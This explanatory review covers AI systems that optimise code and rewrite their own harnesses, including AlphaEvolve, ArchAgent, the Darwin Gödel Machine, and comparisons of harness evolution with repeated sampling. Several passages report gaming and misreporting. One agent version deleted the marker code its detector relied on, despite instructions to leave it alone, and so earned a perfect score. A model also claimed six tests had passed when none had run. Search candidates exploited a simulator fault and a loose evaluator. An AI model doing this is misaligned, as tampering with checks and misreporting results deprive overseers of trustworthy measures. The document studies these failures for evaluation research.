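That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. AlphaEvolve's search program worked with approximate decimals, but it rounded the final weights to whole numbers and halves so that the equations held exactly. The equations cover every possible input, so a wrong method cannot pass. Anyone with the list of weights can repeat the check without trusting Google.

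The equations guarantee correctness and the multiplication count, but not speed. A method with fewer multiplications may need more additions and move more data, so it can still be slower on a real chip.

### The dispute over 48 multiplications

Critics soon pointed out that older methods had already reached 48 or fewer. Shmuel Winograd published one in the 1960s, based on the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

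The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but the last two can be reused because *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and *y*₁*y*₂ only on a column of the second. For 4 by 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two new products, the four rows need 8 in total, and the four columns need another 8, which gives 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

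Both methods require the entries to commute, meaning that *xy* = *yx*. Expanding the right side of Winograd's identity gives *y*₂*x*₂ where the answer needs *x*₂*y*₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrices, so the method fails when each entry is a block of a larger matrix.

Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods never swap the order of the factors in a product, so they also work on blocks of a larger matrix, and on blocks within those blocks. Most of their value comes from this. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, five levels of AlphaEvolve's method use 48⁵ multiplications, about 10% fewer than Strassen's 49⁵. AlphaEvolve's result is a record for non-commutative methods over the complex numbers, and calling it "the fewest multiplications for two 4 by 4 matrices" without that condition would be false. The number system matters even among non-commutative methods, since DeepMind's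 earlier AlphaTensor reached 47 in 2022, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only rational weights, so it no longer needs complex numbers. They could build directly on AlphaEvolve's method because its weights were public.

### Savings in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's practical gains came from other programs, which were supported by a different kind of evidence. One is a short formula that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's computers, avoid leaving a machine with spare memory but no free processors, or the reverse. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the chosen formula on more recent workloads not used in the search. After Google deployed the formula, measurements across the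 company's computers matched the simulator's results. It recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

Another program chooses how a kernel cuts large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's AI chips. The researchers collected input shapes from people who used the kernel, optimised on half of them and tested on the rest. The kernel became 23% faster on average, but the total training time of Google's Gemini models fell by only 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time, since running it 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by 19%.

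Gemini models generate the proposals in AlphaEvolve, so the system had reduced the cost of training its own successors by 1%. This is far from a self-sustaining loop, because the saving is small and people still decided what to optimise and when to train.

AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's attention step, 32% faster for one configuration. During the search, it tested the code's correctness on random inputs, the same kind of sampled check that had failed for Sakana. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

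Production figures are unlikely to be inflated by accident, because a kernel that skipped computations would spoil the training run. But the figures come from Google, and nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

### ArchAgent and the disappearing writes

Many designs have no exact check and are too expensive to build, so researchers rely on simulators. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, used AlphaEvolve to design a processor's cache replacement policy. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and the replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. The agent wrote policies for a standard simulator, and the researchers scored them by how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle.

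The agent started from Mockingjay, the best human-designed policy, and in 18 days produced a policy that was 0.7% faster without prefetching (loading data before a program uses it) and 0.9% faster with it. The margins are small, but so were those of earlier records in this heavily studied problem. On traces of Google's workloads, another policy beat the best earlier one by 5.3%.

An earlier candidate had seemed far better, beating Mockingjay by 3% and 4% in the same two settings, but its advantage came from a fault in the simulator. When a program writes data, a real processor has to store it somewhere. In the simulator, a policy could skip storing a write in the cache, and the data then vanished. This saved cache space and reduced the load on the simulated memory. The simulator had a check to prevent this, but the compiler removed it when the researchers turned on the settings that made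 simulations fast enough to use.

The simulator replays a record of memory accesses and never computes a program's results, so the exploit produced no wrong answer that could have revealed it. The false gain was about four times as large as the real one, so a search that ranks designs by score would have ranked the exploit above any real improvement it was likely to find.

Simulator results also depend on which programs are run. To save time, the search used runs of up to 100 million instructions, and some gains disappeared in longer runs. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked the winning policy on a billion instructions per program. They used the same 19 programs as in the search, so the check shows that the gain lasts through a longer run but doesn't show whether it extends to other software. The Google result has the same limit. Its search used 20 million instructions and its final test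 used 75 million, both on the same 11 workloads.

Mockingjay, the human-designed record-holder, outperforms the older policies on the standard programs, but on Google's workloads with prefetching it was 9.5% slower than discarding the least recently used data. A company that knows what its computers will run can still benefit from a policy fitted closely to those programs. Gupta and colleagues tuned 13 settings of their policy separately for each program, which added another 1.5%. They tuned and tested on the same runs, so the figure applies only to those programs.

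The simulator also leaves out chip area and clock speed, and it did not enforce the competition's storage limit. The researchers put the limit in the agent's instructions and checked the final designs by hand. A lead of 0.9% could shrink or vanish once someone builds the policy in hardware.

### Closing the gaps

Exact arithmetic does not help if the evaluator tests for the wrong thing. In November 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao described using AlphaEvolve to look for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the differences between their distances were too small for the evaluator to detect. A complete specification would have required the corners to be well separated, which a human reader would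 have taken for granted.

Such assumptions take time to find. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. Any account of how much the agent did by itself should include this human work.

Independent checks also have to cover the measurements that a comparison relies on. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with Sakana's archive. For each of 59 tasks, it reviewed Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, moving on to the next fastest if that one cheated or merely called PyTorch. But it used the speed-ups Sakana had reported instead of running the kernels again. The review could exclude kernels with those faults, but any timing errors in the remaining ones stayed in the comparison.

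The closest thing to a production test for kernels is to run them in the software that serves a real model. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does this and measures how long users wait for the first token and each later one, along with the model's accuracy. If a kernel hides work in a second queue, the model either waits for that work, which delays the response, or continues without it and gives wrong answers. The test uses only a sample of prompts, so it could miss a rare numerical error, but a kernel that does nothing would be very unlikely to pass.

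## Agents that rewrite their own code

Some research agents edit their own harness, rather than a separate artifact such as a GPU kernel or a cache policy. The language model inside the harness stays fixed. Each new version of the agent is both a successor and a candidate to make the next round of changes, as recursive self-improvement requires.

### From proofs to experiments

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. According to *Goedel Machines*, such rewrites are globally optimal, subject to the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel found on what a formal system can prove. The proof has to cover the machine's whole future, including later rewrites, so a change that raised performance now but made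 the machine much worse at improving itself would fail.

The design is impractical because nobody can prove that a change will improve a system built around a language model. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with an experiment, in which the system makes the change and tests the new version on programming tasks. This made self-modification practical but gave up the guarantee about the future, because the test measures only how well the new version writes code today.

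### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one simple coding agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
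3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it gets a longer test.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score *α*, between 0 and 1, and on *n*, the number of working children it already has. It is proportional to

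1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children. So the search keeps returning to agents with few children. In the main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their parents and would have been discarded by a rule that kept only improvements.

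The agents could not change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions for diagnosing failures.

### What the search gained

On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Polyglot is a set of 225 programming tasks in several languages. The share solved rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225.

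The difference is consistent with selection bias. If both agents repeated their results on the 50 search tasks, the best agent solved about 29% of the other 175, still about double the starting agent's 14%. In that case, the gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search and about 14 on the rest. The SWE-bench figure can't be corrected this way because it comes from tasks that guided the search.

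The changes were useful but familiar. One version could replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Later ones attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best answer. The better agents also cost more to run, so part of the gain may come from spending more on each task.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the search with parts removed or changed:

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
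|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit became the starting point for everything that followed. Self-modification helped less, adding only five tasks out of 50 on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result there was not due to a single lucky run. But the budgets were unequal on SWE-bench, where a full run cost about $22,000 and a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. None of these experiments tested the simplest alternative, which is to spend the money on repeated attempts by the starting agent.

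The transfer tests gave mixed results:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
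| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, which is good evidence that its improvements were general. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. With either Claude model, its advantage on Polyglot was about three tasks out of 225. The search that produced it tested agents with o3-mini, so many of its changes may have compensated for that model's weaknesses.

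### A perfect score without a repair

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its own agents. When the input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it listed six tests as passed, though none of them had run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the harness add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent got up to one point for avoiding imitations and, if it avoided them, up to one more for using real tools.

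One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, and the detector found nothing.

This is an evaluator exploit, and it was possible because the code the agents were revising included part of the evaluation pipeline. The researchers had hidden the detector itself from the agents, and such exploits were more common when they left it visible.

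### Is a better coder also a better improver?

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects for coding ability, on the assumption that a better coder will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because rewriting a harness is a coding task. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a similar system and expresses the hope that gains in coding will compound as the agent uses them in later rounds. But improving an agent also takes judgement about what to change, and a programming test may not measure that. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, much of that judgement came from o1 and its fixed instructions.

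Some evidence supports the assumption. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits. But the two searches were soon revising different agents, so the difference could come from the code being revised as well as from the agent revising it.

A swap test separates these explanations. The old and new versions each improve a copy of the same agent on the same budget, and evaluators then compare the successors on held-out tasks.

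Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the average held-out gain when improver *I* works on starting agent *s*. The new improver *I*′ is better than *I* for that starting agent if *g*(*s*, *I*′) > *g*(*s*, *I*).

Here is an example with invented numbers. An old improver raises an agent's score from 20% to 40%. The resulting agent becomes the new improver and raises its own score from 40% to 48%. The gains have fallen from 20 points to 8, so progress seems to be slowing. A swap test fills in the two missing combinations:

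| Starting agent | Successor built by the old improver | Successor built by the new improver |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 20% | 40% | 46% |
| Scores 40% | 43% | 48% |

The new improver does better with both starting agents, by 6 and 5 points. Its gain looked small only because its starting agent was harder to improve.

The original run recorded only the top-left and bottom-right results. Chen and colleagues prove that if each starting agent always appears with the same improver, the data would look the same even if the improver made no difference. Of the 26 studies in their census that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test.

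*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that the budget should include the resources used to find and check changes. It also recommends recording what the successor can no longer do, since a new ability may have displaced an old one.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested the assumption differently, by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. The paper borrows the biological term "clade", meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent its clade will eventually contain.

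The scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent were poor predictors of this potential. Across the two systems and two benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, which means that a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for only about 7% to 19% of the variation in potential.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the results of the whole clade instead:

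estimated potential = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks and its children pass 12 of 40. Agent B passes 24 of 60, and its children pass 26 of 40. A's own score is higher, 50% against 40%, but B's clade has passed 50 of 100 tasks and A's has passed 42, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to edit B next. It chooses partly at random, which gives agents with few results a chance of being picked.

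This estimate correlated with later potential at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Part of its advantage over a single agent's score may come from having more data, because a score on a few dozen tasks is noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The finding therefore shows that a short coding test is a poor guide to an agent's later potential, but true coding ability may still be a better one.

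A high clade score doesn't prove that an agent is a good improver. An agent can have successful descendants because it edits well, or because its code is a good base for others to build on. A swap test separates these two causes, which the clade score combines. The combined score is still useful for choosing which agent to edit next. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing clade-metaproductivity exactly would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions under simplifying assumptions, including that proofs use no resources and each modification uses a fixed amount.

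The method found an agent that solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the other two systems, and the method used less computing time. All three figures would fit a test of 60 tasks, in which case the agent beat the runner-up by two tasks.

The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade method but gave the editing agent more evidence. The editing agent could compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, instead of studying one failure at a time. Changes to the harness raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, while the weights of the underlying 35-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed fixed. However, people designed these ways of editing, and Polyglot measures skill at coding, not at improving agents.

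### AIDE² on unseen tasks

AIDE² comes closer to selecting for the right skill, because it grades agents on AI research tasks instead of ordinary programming. Its eight-day run kept seven rewrites, the last at step 85. The four outside benchmarks covered programming-contest puzzles, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. Only weather forecasting was unlike anything in the selection tasks.

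In the weather task, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. The versions from steps 47 and 85 found the same family of improvements in all three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built agent found a comparable solution in at most one run each. This was a single task, but it is good evidence that the rewrites did more than adapt the agent to its selection tests.

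Later versions were not always better. The step-85 agent did best on the contest puzzles and research code, but the step-47 agent did best on the other two benchmarks. The last two rewrites raised the grade used for selection but brought no consistent gain elsewhere.

Much of the improvement probably came from shorter prompts, which can allow more attempts on a fixed budget. The starting agent put its full history into every prompt for a new or improved solution, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made the typical prompt about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others.

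Srikanth and colleagues also found additions of doubtful value. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored high by luck, but it never changed the choice when they replayed it on the outside benchmarks. Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one case failed. This was a real repair, unlike the deletion of markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it may have raised the agent's grade by restoring points that earlier versions lost. That would make grades from before and after the repair slightly hard to compare, a problem the outside benchmarks avoid.

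The swap test was less informative. The step-47 agent and the human-built one each had to improve the step-47 agent, and they finished nearly tied. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues considered even this difference inconclusive.

The test also could not show whether the step-47 agent had become better at improving agents than the original starting agent, because the original never served as the improver. The final grades came from the tasks used for selection, not from held-out ones. The main run had also ended near 0.78, which may be close to the best this loop can achieve on those tasks. If so, even a much better improver could not have scored much higher.

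More runs would take a lot of compute. Suppose the final grade varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true difference between two improvers is 0.005. With *n* runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice the standard error, each improver needs 32 runs of 50 steps.

### A full swap test

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear result from a swap test with held-out tasks. The system it describes extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each version contains a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. This design removes the fixed instructions for finding improvements and lets the system work on jobs other than coding.

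The system first spent 100 rounds learning to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. The researchers then gave it a new job, grading solutions to mathematics-olympiad problems. They held each improver fixed for 50 rounds, so it could change only the task agent, and repeated each test five times.

| Improver | Starting task agent | Median gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
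|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The first and third rows give the results of the swap test, in which both improvers started with the same task agent and had the same number of rounds. Only the evolved improver made much progress, so almost all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task agent that had evolved with it. People had also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to the first two jobs, but its improvers gained nothing on the third.

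The evolved improvers had developed methods that could help with almost any task. They kept a history of scores and wrote notes about what had worked. One note described a change that had made the paper reviewer accept nearly everything, and included a plan to correct this.

But the starting point makes the gain look larger than it probably was. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the underlying model could not grade mathematics. Fixing the format could make the score jump. The original improver usually failed to do even this in 50 rounds, so the evolved one had clearly become better at something useful. It is less certain how much better it would be at improving a grader that already worked. The budget was also set in rounds, not money, and a round could cost more with one improver than with the other.

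The advantage was much smaller in a longer experiment. The researchers let the improvers rewrite themselves and ran the system for 200 rounds on the grading job. Systems that started with evolved agents reached a median accuracy of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience had given the system a head start, but there was no clear sign that its gains were compounding. Chen and colleagues would accept that gains compound only if, in a series of swap tests, each new improver beat the last by a wider margin.

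Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried a harder starting point, ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for the same benchmark. After 200 rounds with an evolved improver, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain could not have come from fixing a broken format. But they did no matching run with the original improver, so the experiment does not show which improver is better when the starting agent already works.

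## Testing self-improvement against repeated attempts

A coding agent that fails a task may succeed on its second or third try with no change to its harness. Yet most studies of evolving harnesses, including the one that introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, did not compare the search for better harnesses with extra attempts by the original agent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the comparison in July and expanded it in October. They criticized earlier studies for not giving repeated attempts the same budget and feedback as the search, and for reporting final scores on the same tasks that had guided the search. The first problem is much like the missing random baselines in neural architecture search.

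### Four ways to spend five attempts

In Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agent types commands to carry out 89 tasks, such as building old software or recovering a damaged database. Small programs called unit tests check whether each attempt succeeded. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started every method from the same minimal harness, which provided only a command line, and allowed five attempts per task.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
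- Sequential refinement has the agent revise its solution after each attempt, using whatever feedback is available.
- Harness evolution has a second agent study the attempts at all the tasks and rewrite one harness that every task shares.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness for each task separately.

They scored the methods in two ways. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* at task *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. For *n* tasks with five attempts each,

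pass@1 = (1/5*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

pass@5 = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@5 is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five attempts. If an agent solves one of two tasks in all five attempts and the other in only one, its pass@1 is 60% and its pass@5 is 100%.

In one experiment, the methods could not see the unit tests, so the agents had to judge their own work. Pass@1, averaged over the models, was 68.2% for the starting harness, 72.3% for parallel sampling and 67.4% for harness evolution. In another experiment, the methods could use the tests, and pass@5 was 82.0% for parallel sampling, 87.1% for sequential refinement and 79.0% for harness evolution.

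Doubling the budget did not change the picture for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that gained most from harness evolution:

| Method, with Claude Opus 4.6 | No tests, 5 attempts | No tests, 10 attempts | Tests, solved in any of 5 | Tests, solved in any of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 69.9% | 69.5% | – | – |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7% | 73.6% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0% | 71.6% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
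| Harness evolution | 71.4% | 71.9% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Harness scaling | 76.0% | 73.6% | 89.9% | 94.4% |

In the last two columns, the two methods that learn from failures at a particular task, sequential refinement and harness scaling, do best. Whether they use what they learn to change the solution or the harness seems to matter little. A harness shared by all tasks does no better than five fresh attempts.

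The averages also suggest why more attempts eventually stop helping. If each attempt at every task had a 68.2% chance of success, five independent attempts would solve 99.7% of the tasks (1 − 0.318⁵). Parallel sampling solved 82.0%, so many of the failures must come from tasks that the models almost never solve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the same limit when they read the harness edits. Most edits were sensible but mainly saved time on tasks the agent could already do, and some recorded facts about single tasks, such as which version of a program to install.

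### What 89 tasks can settle

The experiment is small for the conclusions drawn from it. Four months later, *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) ran ten agents through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 eight times each. An agent's score typically varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.8 points. Averaging over several attempts and models reduces this noise, but the 0.8-point difference between harness evolution and the starting harness is still too small to distinguish from it. Parallel sampling's 4.9-point lead over harness evolution is more likely to be real, though repeating the experiment could easily halve it. It is safer to conclude that harness evolution showed no advantage than that it does harm.

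The pass@1 comparison with unit tests available is also unfair to harness evolution. With Opus 4.6, parallel sampling scored 84.8% and harness evolution scored 73.0%. But parallel sampling used the tests to pick its answer, and the same tests then scored that answer, whereas the evolved harness's pass@1 is an average over all its attempts. On pass@5, which allows both methods five attempts, the gap is 1.6 points.

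Which measure matters depends on the user's problem. Someone with a fixed list of tasks, each with a reliable test, should probably run more attempts. For someone who wants an agent for next month's tasks, the important result is the one on new tasks. The tests for choosing among attempts don't exist yet, but a better harness would help on all those tasks.

### Evolved harnesses on new tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the evolved harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 63.3% to 64.5% and did not change GPT-5.4's score of 72.1%. With a budget of ten instead of five, Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.3 points.

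They blamed severe overfitting, but harness evolution had raised Opus 4.6's pass@1 by only 3.1 points even on the tasks that guided the search, with unit tests available. Also, 34 tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement. In *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a held-out test of 26 tasks showed a gain of 5.1 points, only 0.78 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of about 6.5 points. With 34 similar tasks, the standard error would be nearly 6 points. The result for Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence against a gain of 15 points but not against one of 5.

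Some other searches did produce large gains on held-out tasks. Luo and colleagues evolved harnesses for Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on seven benchmarks. Before accepting a new harness, their system checks that the new code actually runs and that the gain over the parent is at least 1.96 standard errors. Held-out scores rose by 5.1 to 15.4 points, and six of the seven gains were statistically significant. On a terminal benchmark like the one Wang, Zhu and colleagues used, pass@1 rose from 36.1% to 45.4%.

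Most of the improvement came from fixing a specific weakness in the small model, which often used up its reasoning budget and returned an empty answer. The new harness detected this and tried again with reasoning turned off. Neither giving the model 16 times as many tokens nor turning reasoning off everywhere brought the same gain on programming tasks. On AppWorld, a test of operating apps, a final self-check that helped the 27-billion-parameter model added only 0.2 points for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

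Luo and colleagues did not give repeated sampling the same budget as their search, but their results allow a partial comparison. The starting harness, with a perfect checker picking the best of three attempts, beats a single attempt with the evolved harness on five of the seven benchmarks. When both harnesses get three attempts, the evolved one wins on all seven, by 5.5 to 15.4 points, so better harnesses and repeated attempts can evidently be combined. It is less clear that the gains show self-improvement, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the harnesses and may have supplied knowledge that the small model lacked.

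*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuHarness, which avoids that problem by using the same model for every step. It turns recurring failures into a list of criteria and updates the list as the harness improves. A judge checks each attempt against the criteria without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Across five types of task, the average held-out score rose from 44.2% to 53.7% with one small model and from 24.5% to 38.0% with another. AHE, the method Wang, Zhu and colleagues based their harness evolution on, also gained about 5 points with each model. Chen, Yan and colleagues did not test repeated sampling either.

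The strongest evidence about a more capable model is in *Beneath the Surface*. Wang, Wang and colleagues applied four search methods to GPT-5.4, using two starting harnesses and two benchmarks, and ran each of the 16 evolved agents eight times. Ten of the agents became more reliable on held-out tasks. The paper reports how much the search tasks and the held-out tasks each contributed to the overall change, so dividing each contribution by that group's share of the benchmark gives the gain within the group. On Terminal-Bench 2, the evolved agents gained an average of 2.9 points on the search tasks and 2.1 on the held-out tasks. On a set of banking tasks, they gained an average of 2.6 points on the search tasks and 1.1 on the held-out tasks.

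A true gain of one or two points for a strong model would be consistent with these results and with the near-zero result on 34 tasks. Weak models appear to gain more because they make more mistakes that a harness can catch.

*Beneath the Surface* also reports that every evolved agent lost some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once in eight attempts. Some of those losses may be due to chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, so if the same agent were tested twice, about half the time it would solve the task in one test but not the other.

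### Where changing the harness pays

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was poorly suited to showing gains, because a command line is already enough for most of its solvable tasks. They therefore also tested on long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets feedback as it plays. Harness scaling beat the search baseline by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench.

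The 80% refers to a score that rewards efficiency. For each completed level, ARC-AGI-3 gives

min(1.15, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs 200 actions where a person needs 100 scores 0.25. If it cuts its actions by a quarter, to 150, its score rises by 78%, to 0.44. The number of levels completed rose less than the score. When the agent could change its memory, skills and tools in VISTA, a harness that people had designed for such games, the average number of levels completed per game rose from 4.5 to 6.2 out of 7.3 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 3.5 to 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra had completed only 1.1 levels with an ordinary coding harness, so the human design helped it more than the agent's later changes did.

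Tools produced much of the gain. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols exactly and finished the game in 256 actions. Across the 25 games, each model ran each tool it wrote about ten times on average, so a tool could soon save more work than it took to write.

These are good results for adaptation within a game, but they do not show whether a harness from one game helps in another. The matched budget was a limit of 2,000 game actions, which did not include reasoning or inspecting stored images, so an agent could save actions by using more tokens.

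*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also reports gains on text games, including 39.3 points on the grid game BabyAI, though on the same tasks that the search used. On two groups of simple puzzles, evolved harnesses solved 98% and 100% of held-out tasks. Changing the harness did not help in NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. Zhou attributes this to the model's limited ability and the lack of useful feedback.

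### The price of checking each change

In one run in *Beneath the Surface*, AHE spent $853 improving an agent's harness for Terminal-Bench 2. The starting agent cost about 78 cents per attempt, so the same money would have paid for 12 more attempts at each of the 89 tasks. The evolved agent solved 70.2% of tasks per attempt, compared with 65.9% for the starting agent. With eight attempts per task, the starting agent solved 86.5% of tasks at least once.

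However, the search is paid for only once, while repeated attempts add to the cost of every task. The evolved agent was also about 14 cents cheaper per attempt, so it would recoup the cost of the search after roughly 6,000 attempts even if its extra successes were worth nothing. A company with a steady flow of similar work could easily reach that number. But eight of the 11 evolved agents that became more reliable cost more to run.

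Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured the cost for agents that improve while they work. Tasks arrive one after another, and each counts towards the score before the agent can learn from it. The "RSI tax" is the number of tokens spent on improvement, as opposed to doing the tasks:

total tokens = task tokens + RSI tax

The tests covered several methods, using two models on 105 tasks in software repositories and 89 terminal tasks. Three methods that search for better harnesses or skills, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, always spent more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. Between 74.8% and 93.6% of the improvement tokens went to verification, which means running old and new versions again on completed tasks to compare them. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meta-Harness used 763 million tokens in total, while the unchanged agent used 186 million. The unchanged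 agent could have tried every task four times with the tokens Meta-Harness used.

A very simple method matched or beat the accuracy of the three searches in all four combinations of model and task type, with 66 to 71% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its failures and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it then sees during later tasks. The method does not check whether the new note is better. It also solved 225 of 388 tasks, compared with 207 for the unchanged agent, while using 3.6% more tokens than that agent.

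The comparisons of accuracy and token use both need some caution. Zhang and colleagues ran each method once, with the terminal tasks in a single order, and 18 extra successes in 388 tasks could be partly luck. The setting also made the searches use more tokens than their designers may have intended. For example, EvoSkill normally tests candidates on a fixed set of tasks, but here it had to retest its saved versions as new tasks arrived. In one combination, the retesting used 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves.

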